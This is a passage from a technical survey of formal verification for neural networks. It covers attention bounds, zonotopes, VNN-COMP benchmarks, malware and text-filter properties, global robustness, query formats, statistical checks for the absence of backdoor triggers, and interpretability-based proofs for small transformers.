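The first bound is exact where v = 1 and the second where v = 0. Using the first for both products gives y ≤ w1 + w2 ≤ 1.01, which proves the property. Using the second for both gives y ≤ 0.731·(v1 + v2), which can again be as large as 1.462.

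The second plane is better for other questions, such as whether y ever exceeds v1 + v2. It proves immediately that y does not, because 0.731·(v1 + v2) is never larger than v1 + v2. With the first plane, y could be as high as 0.47 when v1 and v2 are both 0.

### Choosing a plane with a ReLU

*Robustness Verification for Transformers*, by Zhouxing Shi and colleagues, introduced linear bounds of this kind for attention. Its method always uses the same one of the two planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) look for a better choice with their method BuFFeT, described in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*.

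If A and B are the two upper planes, the smaller of them is always a valid bound and is at least as tight as either. But taking the smaller of two planes produces a surface with a fold, and the verifier would have to follow both sides of it. A score that adds up 64 products would have 2⁶⁴ combinations of planes. The fold can be written with a ReLU:

    min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B)

A verifier already knows how to relax a ReLU. Replacing ReLU(A − B) with its lower line α·(A − B), where α is between 0 and 1, gives

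    w·v ≤ (1 − α)·A + α·B

This is again a single plane, valid for every α in that range. It equals one of the original planes at α = 0 and the other at α = 1.

BuFFeT has two versions. One picks a plane by a simple rule based on the range of the ReLU's input. The other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts the bounds step by step with an optimiser, much as α-CROWN tunes its lower lines for ordinary ReLUs, and stops once the bounds prove the property.

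Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested both versions of BuFFeT on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of text, including versions of TinyBERT, a compressed form of the language model BERT. Each transformer had 140 verification tasks. In each task, the vectors of chosen words can move by up to ε, and the verifier searches for the largest ε at which it can still prove that the label stays the same. On most of the 1,400 tasks, BuFFeT gave more precise results than the earlier fixed plane, but it took longer. Of the two versions, o-BuFFeT was the stronger. The fixed plane was the only baseline, so the results don't show how BuFFeT would compare with a verifier that also splits the problem into cases.

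### Zonotopes through attention

Through their shared error terms, zonotopes can record that the weights add up to 1. In the two-token layer, with every error term between −1 and 1,

    w1 = 0.5 + 0.231·e1,   w2 = 0.5 − 0.231·e1
    v1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e2,     v2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e3

Multiplying out and adding gives

    y = 0.5 + 0.25·e2 + 0.25·e3 + 0.116·e1·e2 − 0.116·e1·e3

A zonotope can't contain a product of error terms, so the verifier replaces e1·e2 and e1·e3 with two new terms. The upper bound on y is then about 1.23, which is better than 1.462 but not enough to prove that y is at most 1.1. For y to reach 1.23, e2 and e3 would both have to be 1 while e1·e2 and e1·e3 had opposite signs, which is impossible.

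Two papers apply zonotopes to language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) aims to certify fairness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the tool CORA and presents incompleteness as the usual trade-off for scaling to large networks.

### Branching on curves

Branch and bound has an obvious place to split an unstable ReLU, at z = 0, because the function is exactly linear on each side. A sigmoid has no such point, since every piece remains curved however often a verifier splits it.

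For z between −4 and 4, the closest pair of parallel lines enclosing the sigmoid is 0.20 apart. Splitting at 0 reduces the distance to 0.14 in each half, and further splits at −2 and 2 reduce it to at most 0.04. Because the second round of splitting helps much more than the first, a verifier that always splits at 0 and chooses splits by their immediate gain could easily pick the wrong neuron or the wrong point.

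*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) deals with both choices. Its framework, GenBaB, computes good splitting points for each kind of function in advance and stores them in a lookup table. To decide which neuron to split, it uses the linear bounds already computed to estimate how much each split would tighten the result, without running the whole calculation for every candidate. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which also won the competition in 2023 and 2024.

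GenBaB can handle operations other than activation functions, and Shi and colleagues apply it to networks that predict settings for a power grid. The competition has a benchmark on the same problem, in which the property depends on the equations of alternating current. Ladner and colleagues explain that the older property format couldn't express sines and cosines, so the benchmark's designers built those equations into the network as extra layers. Because of these layers, a verifier that handles only ReLUs can't process the query, even though the trained part of the network has no other activation function.

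### How large the verified models are

The α,β-CROWN team also designed the competition's benchmark of vision transformers, which sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The team made the models shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 59.78% | 62.21% |
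| Main training method | Adversarial | Adversarial, with a small interval-bound term |

The benchmark's models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation divides by fixed numbers, so it is linear and needs no relaxation. The benchmark therefore does not test how well verifiers handle the division in layer normalisation, which is standard in language models.

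Each model has 100 queries with a limit of 100 seconds, and every colour value can change by up to 1/255. The designers removed most of the queries with counterexamples, as well as images that a basic CROWN-style method could verify easily. The best result in 2026 was 123 proofs, excluding ACT's 200, which are unconfirmed.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles larger models but gives a weaker guarantee. It certifies a model's internal mechanisms and also checks its final outputs. The smaller of its two models, BERT-tiny, has two layers and 4.4 million parameters. About 3.9 million of those are in the table that turns words into vectors, and the check starts after that table, so it has far fewer parameters to analyse. The larger model, GPT-2, has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The property checked is that its top choice for the next token stays the same when the input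 vectors change slightly.

The method approximates the network near the input using its Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. GPT-2 scores each of 50,257 tokens, and computing the Jacobian for every score would be intractable, so the method builds the zonotope for only a limited number of scores. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

These certificates aren't proofs in the sense used so far, because the method depends on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of the certificates were false. With 2.0, the researchers found no false ones in 450 cases (150 samples at three radii each). A sound verifier needs a multiplier derived from the network, because one chosen by experiment could still fail on an untested case.

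The developers of NeuralSAT are also working on language models. Ladner and colleagues list a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen, *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is the family of shapes that a verifier uses to enclose a layer's possible values. The name suggests that these shapes are a form of zonotope, and the word "towards" suggests that the method is not yet finished for large models.

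GPT-2, from 2019, is small by current standards but has more than 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as that vision transformer.

### Difficulty from size and difficulty from functions

A rough comparison from the 2026 competition suggests that exponentials and products make transformers hard to verify even when they are small. One of its other benchmarks uses two residual networks, built from convolutions and ReLUs, on CIFAR-100 photographs. It has the same number of queries and time limit as the vision transformer benchmark, and a similar filter against easy cases. On the residual networks, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of 200 properties and found counterexamples to 33 others. The vision transformers are more than 30 times smaller,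 yet the best undisputed result on them was 123 proofs, and hardly any of the other properties are known to be false.

This suggests that attention is much harder to verify than an equal amount of convolution and ReLU. But training may account for part of the difference. The residual networks were trained with CROWN's own bounds, which makes such bounds tighter, while the transformers were trained mostly with adversarial methods. A cleaner test would train the same transformer twice with the same method, once with softmax and once with a piecewise-linear replacement.

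The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The competition's image generators have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers, but each has only five inputs. Four control the scene and one controls the distance to a vehicle. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN both solved 20 of the 21 queries. As with ACAS Xu, a verifier can cut a five-dimensional region into small pieces, and an exponential is almost a straight line on a small enough piece.

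For a language model, the number of tokens matters more. An attention head compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. The three-layer vision transformer cuts a 32-by-32 image into 16 patches, which gives about 2,300 attention weights. GPT-2 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers and reads up to 1,024 tokens. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but a full-length text still involves about 75 million weights. Computing each weight takes an exponential and a division, and the weight then multiplies a value vector. The relaxation adds error at each of these steps, and later layers magnify it.

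Length also makes verification harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. The paper argues that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as a pattern that all the texts must match.

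It also considers limiting how fast the whole model's output can change, but rejects this as a way round the problem. Such limits become very pessimistic when multiplied across many layers. Enforcing them would also prevent the sharp changes in attention weights that the model needs to pick out one relevant token among many. Finally, the limits are defined by distances between vectors, while the inputs that matter are strings of text.

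## Malware detectors and text filters, where the security property is hard to encode

Transformers are hard to verify because of the computations they perform. A malware detector or text filter may use a much simpler network that a solver can handle easily, but it can still be hard to verify because the security property is difficult to write as inequalities on the network's inputs.

### A box around a program

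A malware detector usually turns a program into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, before the network sees it. Suppose there are three features: the file's size in kilobytes, the number of functions it imports, and a 1 or 0 for whether it can open a network connection. One piece of malware has the vector (300, 40, 1). A local robustness query for it might use the box

    290 ≤ size ≤ 310,   38 ≤ imports ≤ 42,   0.9 ≤ network ≤ 1

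Most vectors in this box don't belong to any program, because a program can't import 39.5 functions. A solver may return one of them as a counterexample, and running the network on it will confirm the result, but an attacker can't use it. The box also excludes an easy attack. Appending 5,000 kilobytes of unused data leaves the malware working and changes its vector to (5300, 40, 1), far outside the box.

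A better property starts from the edits an attacker can make. If the attacker can only add things, the query can let each feature rise and never fall:

    300 ≤ size ≤ 10000,   40 ≤ imports ≤ 500,   network = 1

This is still a box, so any verifier can process it, and it covers every addition up to those limits. Yizheng Chen and colleagues took this approach in a 2020 paper on training robust PDF malware classifiers. Their properties let the attacker insert or delete parts of a document.

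A PDF file is a tree of objects, so a classifier can use one 0-or-1 feature for each path that may occur. For an insertion under one branch, the query lets every feature of that branch that is 0 take any value up to 1 and fixes all the others. For a deletion, it lets the features that are 1 fall to 0. These ranges still allow some impossible combinations, since a path can't exist without the path above it. The constraint "child ≤ parent" rules them out, but it links two features instead of setting a range for one. Edits that rewrite the malicious code itself are harder to cover, because they can change many features at once in ways that depend on the program.

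VNN-COMP has a malware benchmark called MalBeWare, with 150 queries on three networks. Ladner and colleagues had no description from its designers when they wrote their report, but they list networks with convolutional layers, 102,000 to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. The convolutional layers and number of inputs would fit a program displayed as a 64-by-64 image, with one pixel per byte or group of bytes. If the inputs are such images and the properties are ordinary boxes around them, the properties have the same weakness as the first box above.

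The networks themselves were manageable. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the competition's regular track, and at least 178 of the 209 it missed were on image benchmarks, so it must have answered at least 119 of the 150 MalBeWare queries. No other tool can have answered more of them, given α,β-CROWN's overall score. It lost 56 points in total, about 17 on SoundnessBench and at least 38.5 on the vision transformers. That leaves at most about half a point, and answering even one MalBeWare query fewer than another tool would have lowered its score by more than that.

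### A rectangle around a sentence

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. Replacing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Luca Arnaboldi and Tanvi Dinkar therefore built the input regions in their safeNLP benchmark from rewordings.

It uses two datasets. R-U-A-Robot contains questions to a chatbot about whether it is human, which European law requires it to answer truthfully. The other contains medical queries, where a chatbot's advice could do harm. In both, the designers sorted the sentences into a positive and a negative class. A classifier that separates the two classes can screen messages before they reach a larger system.

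For every positive sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase whole sentences. They then used another language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, here with 30 numbers. The input region is the smallest hyper-rectangle that contains all the variants' embeddings. In two dimensions, for example, embeddings at (0.2, 0.8), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6) give

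    0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.4,   0.6 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.8

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, with 4,226 parameters. A solver can prove that the network labels every vector in the rectangle positive.

The proof doesn't cover every rewording of the sentence. In the two-dimensional example, a new variant with the embedding (0.45, 0.65) would lie outside the rectangle, and the classifier could give it any label. The rectangle also includes the corner (0.4, 0.8), although no known variant is near it. If a harmless sentence about something else has that embedding, the solver has proved that the filter will raise a false alarm. A rectangle in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, so a few dozen variants sample very little of it.

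A counterexample is also less informative than for an image, because the vector that the solver finds may not correspond to any sentence. An attacker types words and can't choose the 30 numbers directly. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which produces the embeddings, so replacing that model with a newer version would make the proof useless even if the classifier stayed the same.

The queries are easy because they leave out the language model. By the same count as for MalBeWare, α,β-CROWN answered at least 1,049 of the 1,080 queries, each with a 20-second limit. Including Sentence-BERT would have required verifying a transformer far larger than the competition's vision transformers.

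### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, and Cordeiro and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. The property that matters concerns programs, sentences or metres, but the solver proves something about the normalised numbers that a network receives. A practical way to connect the two is missing.

The Vehicle paper divides a proof about a complete system into three parts. Its example is a car that a neural network must keep on a road six metres wide. The crosswind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Write p for the current sensor reading, q for the previous one and v for the network's correction to the car's sideways velocity. The three parts are:

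1. The car stays on the road with any controller for which |v + 2p − q| is less than 1.25 whenever p and q are both between −3.25 and 3.25.
2. Any network with a certain numerical property meets this condition once the code that prepares its inputs is included.
3. The trained network has that numerical property.

Daggitt and his coauthors prove the first part in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and a neural network verifier can prove the third. Proof assistants such as Agda are poorly suited to the second part, the embedding gap, because the numerical property can involve thousands of inputs. Network verifiers are poorly suited too, because they can't reason about arbitrary code that prepares the inputs.

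Their tool, also called Vehicle, lets the user write the property in metres, together with the preparation code, and generates the solver queries. The car's network receives a = (p + 4)/8 and b = (q + 4)/8. Vehicle has to express the property in terms of a and b, so it solves for the original readings:

    p = 8a − 4,   q = 8b − 4

Substituting these and negating the property gives two queries, which share the input range

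    0.09375 ≤ a ≤ 0.90625,   0.09375 ≤ b ≤ 0.90625

and end with one of

    v + 16a − 8b − 4 ≥ 1.25
    v + 16a − 8b − 4 ≤ −1.25

If both are unsatisfiable, the controller has the property in metres as well. Vehicle can also turn the same source text into a training objective and export the verified result to Agda, so the user writes the property once instead of writing three versions that might disagree. CAISAR, another platform with its own specification language, connects to more solvers, but Cordeiro and colleagues consider its language less flexible.

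Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) explain the general algorithm in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. Wherever the property applies a network to an expression, the compiler creates new variables for that network's input and output and records that the input equals the expression. It then solves these equations for the user's variables and substitutes the solutions until only network inputs and outputs remain. If two applications of the same network have provably equal inputs, the compiler merges them, because an extra copy could make the solver's work grow exponentially.

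The compiler solves for whole arrays at once where it can, because solving for each pixel separately would take too long even for a 784-pixel digit image. This kept the growth in compile time linear in tests with up to 6,000 inputs. The compiler turned all ten ACAS Xu properties, written in ordinary units, into 42 queries in about half a second.

This works for the car because the equations for a and b are easy to solve for p and q. A malware detector's feature extractor has no such inverse, since many programs share the same file size and number of imports. Sentence-BERT has no simple inverse either. The compiler allows one network's output to feed another, so a user could include the language model in the property, but the solver would then have to handle the whole transformer, and the user would still have to define which sentences mean the same thing. Vehicle therefore closes the gap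 when the preparation is simple arithmetic, but leaves most of it open for malware and text.

### Properties that compare two runs

Local robustness also applies only around the inputs that the developer chose to test. No useful classifier can satisfy the natural extension to the whole input space, which would require the same label for any two inputs within ε of each other. Two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between classes can be as close as you like and still have different labels.

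In 2024 Anagha Athavale and colleagues proposed a version that allows for these boundaries. If the network is confident about an input, meaning that its largest softmax probability exceeds a threshold, every input within ε must have the same label. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, weaken this further, requiring the labels to match only if the network is confident about both inputs. If a filter passes uncertain cases to a person, it may be acceptable for a small change to turn a confident "malware" into an uncertain "harmless", but not into a confident "harmless".

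Both versions compare two runs of the network, so they are hyper-properties (properties of several runs at once). The direct translation uses two copies of the network, and bounding each copy separately loses the fact that their inputs are close. For example, if two inputs to the small network differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, their outputs differ by at most 0.2. But each output can be anywhere from 0 to 2, so even exact bounds on the separate runs allow a difference of 2.

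Athavale and colleagues carry the difference through the layers as well. Let d1 and d2 be the differences in x1 and x2, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The differences in the two weighted sums are

    d1 + d2   and   d1 − d2

and neither can exceed 0.2 in size. A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign, so h1 and h2 also differ by at most 0.2 each, and y by at most 0.4. A zonotope does slightly better. Each ReLU's difference lies within 0.1 of half the difference in its input, and the two halves add up to d1 because d2 cancels. The bound on the difference in y is then 0.3. The 2026 paper uses this same network as its running example, with inputs from 0 to 1.

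The method needs a zonotope for the pair of inputs that includes every allowed pair and no others. For inputs in [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1, it writes

    x  = 0.95·e + 0.05·s
    x′ = 0.95·e + 0.05·t

where e, s and t each range over [−1, 1]. The shared term e keeps the inputs together, while s and t let each move by itself. Simpler encodings fail. If x′ were x plus an error of up to 0.1, it could reach 1.1, which is outside the input range.

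When the bounds are too loose, the method splits the range of an error term e at 0. This leaves an overlap, so the pair of inputs −0.01 and 0.01 fits in both halves. Splitting the inputs themselves at 0 would be unsound, because neither half would contain that pair.

To avoid the exponentials in softmax, the method replaces the confidence threshold with a linear condition. A confidence above 0.9 implies that the winning score exceeds every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The reverse doesn't hold with more than two classes. With five, a lead of ln 9 over each rival guarantees a confidence of only 9/13, or 69%. Because the linear condition is a relaxation, the tool checks its counterexamples on the real network.

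These are some of the results for their tool, TwoSafe, with a two-hour limit:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Confidence | First input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| Particle classifier | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
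| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| Activity sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |
| Activity sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |

The 2024 method, which gives Marabou two copies of the network, had previously handled at most 15 ReLUs. On the larger networks here, it timed out, ran out of memory or returned spurious counterexamples. The activity network uses data from wearable sensors to classify what a person is doing, and none of the proofs for it needed splitting. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, so a network of the same size trained without the penalty might be harder to verify.

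The ACAS Xu result covers only a region with a distant, much slower intruder, so it isn't global for the whole system. The property may also hold there only because the network never reaches the confidence threshold. Athavale and colleagues found confident inputs for the other three networks but not for this one.

### What the query language could express

Even with a suitable solver, a user needs a way to write such a property down. Suppose we want to prove that raising x1 never lowers the small network's output. The solver should look for an exception:

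    y = f(x1, x2),   y′ = f(x1′, x2)
    x1′ ≥ x1,   y′ < y

VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express this, because it allows only one network, applied once. Ladner and colleagues note that it also lacks linear arithmetic, which rules out conditions such as v + 16a − 8b − 4 ≥ 1.25 in the car example. Cordeiro and colleagues add that it provides no way to refer to hidden neurons. The format also has no formal grammar, so each tool came with its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files.

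Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the network. For the example above, they could build a larger network with inputs x1, x2 and d that contains two copies of f and outputs

    f(x1 + d, x2) − f(x1, x2)   and   x1 + d

The query then requires d to be at least 0, the first output to be negative and the second to be at most 1. The second output is needed only because the old format can't limit a sum of inputs. The power-grid benchmark mentioned earlier uses the same trick for its sines and cosines.

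The LinearizeNN benchmark checks that an aircraft taxiing controller's output stays close to a linear function of its inputs. The benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear function.

NN4Sys required a bigger change to one of its applications, a learned index that predicts where a database stores an item. The original index is a tree of networks, in which the first network's prediction decides which network runs next. This switch was inconvenient to verify or unsupported, so NN4Sys replaces the tree with one larger network. A proof about the larger network does not apply to the original tree.

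Copying a network into a larger file is less drastic, but Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey point out two problems. The user no longer verifies the file that the deployed system runs, and the solver can't easily detect that the two halves are the same network. The second problem matters in the monotonicity example, where both weighted sums rise by exactly x1′ − x1, so y can't fall. Difference tracking proves this without splitting, while a solver that treats the copies as unrelated has four unstable ReLUs and up to 16 activation patterns to consider.

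VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, lets one query declare several networks and use linear and nonlinear arithmetic over their inputs and outputs. It also has a formal grammar, strict types and parsers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in the competition's regular track had a version in the new format, but tools could use the 1.0 version if they didn't support something in the new one.

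Four benchmarks in the extended track had no 1.0 version. Two of them, with 50 queries each, use ACAS Xu networks. Judging by their names, the "monotonic" benchmark probably runs a test like the one above, and the "isomorphic" benchmark probably compares networks with the same structure and different weights. The isomorphic set has 50 networks, so at least five can't be among the original 45.

α,β-CROWN scored 600 out of 600 on the six extended benchmarks, so no tool beat it on either of these two. Scores are scaled to the best tool, so this doesn't mean it answered every query. Vibecheck lost 26 points across all six, so it scored at least 74 on each. Of the six, CORA entered only these two and scored 158 out of 200. PyRAT came third in the extended track with 478. Its developers say its zonotopes let it handle relations between inputs and between networks. Only six of the thirteen tools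 appear in the extended ranking.

### Hidden triggers

Some security properties don't fit the new format either. An attacker who tampers with a network's training can plant a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern that makes the network give any image a chosen label. The statement that a trigger exists is

    there is a change t such that, for every input x, f(x with t) = target

A solver can search for t, but here it would also have to check a claim about every x for each candidate t. Neither VNN-LIB 2.0 nor current solvers support this mixture of "there is" and "for every", so Vehicle's compiler reports an error for such properties.

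A finite sample removes the "for every". We pick N inputs and ask whether one change works on all of them:

    there is a change t such that
    f(s1 with t) = target,   f(s2 with t) = target,   …,   f(sN with t) = target

This is an ordinary query with N copies of the network that share the variables for t. If it is unsatisfiable, no change works on every input, because such a change would also work on the sample. Ten copies of an ACAS Xu network would have 3,000 ReLUs. But the sampled inputs are fixed, so if t affects only a small patch of an image, many ReLUs in the early layers are stable.

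In the small network, suppose the attacker controls x2 and wants y to be at least 0.5 for every x1. With the sample x1 = −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the solver finds x2 = 1, which gives y = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At x1 = −0.75, y is at most 0.25 for any x2, so adding that point to the sample makes the query unsatisfiable. This proves that no value of x2 is a trigger for every x1, but x2 = 1 still works on three quarters of the range, which would satisfy a real attacker.

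Ruling out triggers that work on most inputs requires statistics. A trigger that works on 90% of inputs has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of working on all of five randomly chosen inputs. Suppose the solver proves, for each of ten independent samples of five inputs, that no trigger works on the whole sample. If such a trigger existed, the chance of this result would be at most 0.41¹⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. In a 2022 paper on backdoor attacks, Long Pham and Jun Sun combined sampling with abstract interpretation to verify the absence of triggers.

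The result is a proof for each sample and a statistical conclusion about the rest. The statistical conclusion holds only if the samples resemble the inputs the network will receive in use. Both cover only the kind of change the query allows. If t is a patch of nine pixels in one corner, the query excludes a trigger in the opposite corner or one that tints the whole image.

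## Small transformers proved through an explanation of how they work

The abstractions so far come from general rules, such as merging neurons or enclosing values in a zonotope, which a verifier can apply without any idea of what the network does. Someone who knows how the network computes its answer can sometimes write a much shorter proof. The small network, for example, computes

    y = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|)

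which matches the formulas for all four activation patterns. Both terms are at most 1, so y is at most 2, and the proof needs no cases.

Trained weights are rarely exactly 1 or −1. Suppose each of the network's six weights differs from one of these values by up to 0.01. The formula then describes the calculation only approximately, so the proof must also bound the error. Each weighted sum is off by at most 0.02, so h1 + h2 is at most 2.04. Then y is at most 1.01 × 2.04, or about 2.06, which still proves "y is at most 2.5".

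A wrong explanation can't lead to a false proof as long as the proof covers the whole remainder. If the explanation were y = 2·x1, the remainder y − 2·x1 could be as large as 2. The bound would then be 2 + 2 = 4, which is true but useless.

### Transformers that find the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers. Their explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it uses. They trained 151 models, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no ReLUs and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models are correct on 99.92% of all possible lists.

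According to the explanation, the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the other 47%, so the model should still answer 50.

To see how much of the model this covers, Gross and colleagues multiplied together the weight tables that determine the attention scores. The result is a 64-by-64 table with a score for each pairing of the last number in the list, where the model gives its answer, with a number it attends to. A singular value decomposition splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. In the strongest pattern, the score rises with the attended number and hardly depends on the last one. This pattern has a strength of about 7,800, and the next has about 13, so the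 first accounts for nearly all of the table. The order of the list hardly matters either, since accuracy stayed practically the same when they removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position.

### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

Each proof has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design. The other is a record of running that program on one model, and the number of operations in the run measures the length of the proof. Where the explanation doesn't specify part of the model's behaviour, the program uses the worst case.

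The brute-force proof uses no explanation of how the model works and runs it on all 64⁴ lists of four numbers, about 16.8 million. This is feasible for four numbers, but lists of ten would require about 10¹⁸ runs.

The second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the model is right on the list [10, 50, 30, 20], it is enough to check the simpler lists made from the same numbers that keep 50 as the largest and 20 as the last, with at most one other value, such as [10, 50, 10, 20] and [30, 50, 30, 20]. There are fewer than 64³, or 262,144, combinations of largest, last and other number. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

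The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all those combinations. For example, numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program can replace them all with a single worst case. But worst cases chosen separately may be incompatible, as when interval arithmetic combined two maxima that no single input to the small network produces together. Suppose one quantity is 0 when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, while a second is 10 for odd and 0 for even, give or take 1. Their sum is never below 9, but adding their separate minimums gives −1. The program can avoid most of this loss by taking the second quantity's average for each case, odd and even, and moving it into the first. The first is then always 10, the second varies by at most 1 around 0, and the bound is 9. Without this trick, the guaranteed accuracy of the basic sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

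Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table shows averages over the 151 models. The last column gives an estimate of how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour, given the explanation the proof uses.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
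| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, simplified scores and direct effect of the last number | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof offers by far the best trade-off. It uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The later simplifications lower the guarantee without saving any operations at this size. One reason is that Gross and colleagues couldn't find a shortcut for the copying step, so every proof in the table still calculates that step in full.

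The guarantee also depends on how well the explanation fits the model. Among proofs that keep only the strongest attention pattern, the guarantee was generally higher for models where that pattern was more dominant.

These proofs bound average accuracy over all possible lists, whereas local robustness concerns the inputs around one example. The average covers far more inputs but protects less against an attacker who can choose the list, because the attacker needs only one that the model gets wrong. A guarantee of 95.31% leaves almost 800,000 lists on which the model might be wrong.

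### Small errors that cancel

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is what they call structureless noise. Suppose the score of the correct answer leads by 0.5, and the remainder is 100 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random and independent, the terms typically add up to about 0.1 in either direction, and the model is almost always right. But in the worst case they add up to −1, so the proof fails. With 10,000 terms, the sum is typically about 1 in either direction, and the worst case is −100.

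A proof can't assume the terms have random signs, because the weights and the input determine the signs. Calculating every term would give the exact sum, but the explanation was meant to replace that long computation.

The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. Attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

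They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a step in this direction for untrained networks with random weights. It estimates a network's average output without running the network on samples, and needs less computation than sampling. Such an estimate may be good enough for average accuracy, but it is less useful for security, because an attacker can search for an input that gives all the terms the same sign. If each of the 100 terms takes its sign from a different input value, the attacker can reach the worst case of 1 by setting those 100 values.

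### Modular addition and reorderings

The models that find the largest number have no ReLUs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with a layer of 512 ReLUs, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral:

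    ∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies the model learned, and φ is an angle that ranges over the full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the layer adds up these areas.

The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, which limits the error of each rectangle. Adding these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons and gives a bound that holds for every pair of inputs. For the main model's four frequencies, the bound is 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error is only 3% to 5%. Much of the difference arises because areas where the rectangles overlap partly offset areas they leave uncovered, and Yip and colleagues know no quick way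 to calculate by how much. The bound also covers only one part of the calculation, so it doesn't guarantee the model's accuracy.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) obtained accuracy guarantees for networks with ReLUs. Given two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects, the networks learn to output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in succession. The verifier builds an idealised network that exactly follows the paper's explanation of how the real one works. Because the idealised network is symmetric, a single run shows how far the correct answer's score leads for every pair of inputs. The verifier then computes an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones, and counts the pairs for which the lead exceeds this bound.

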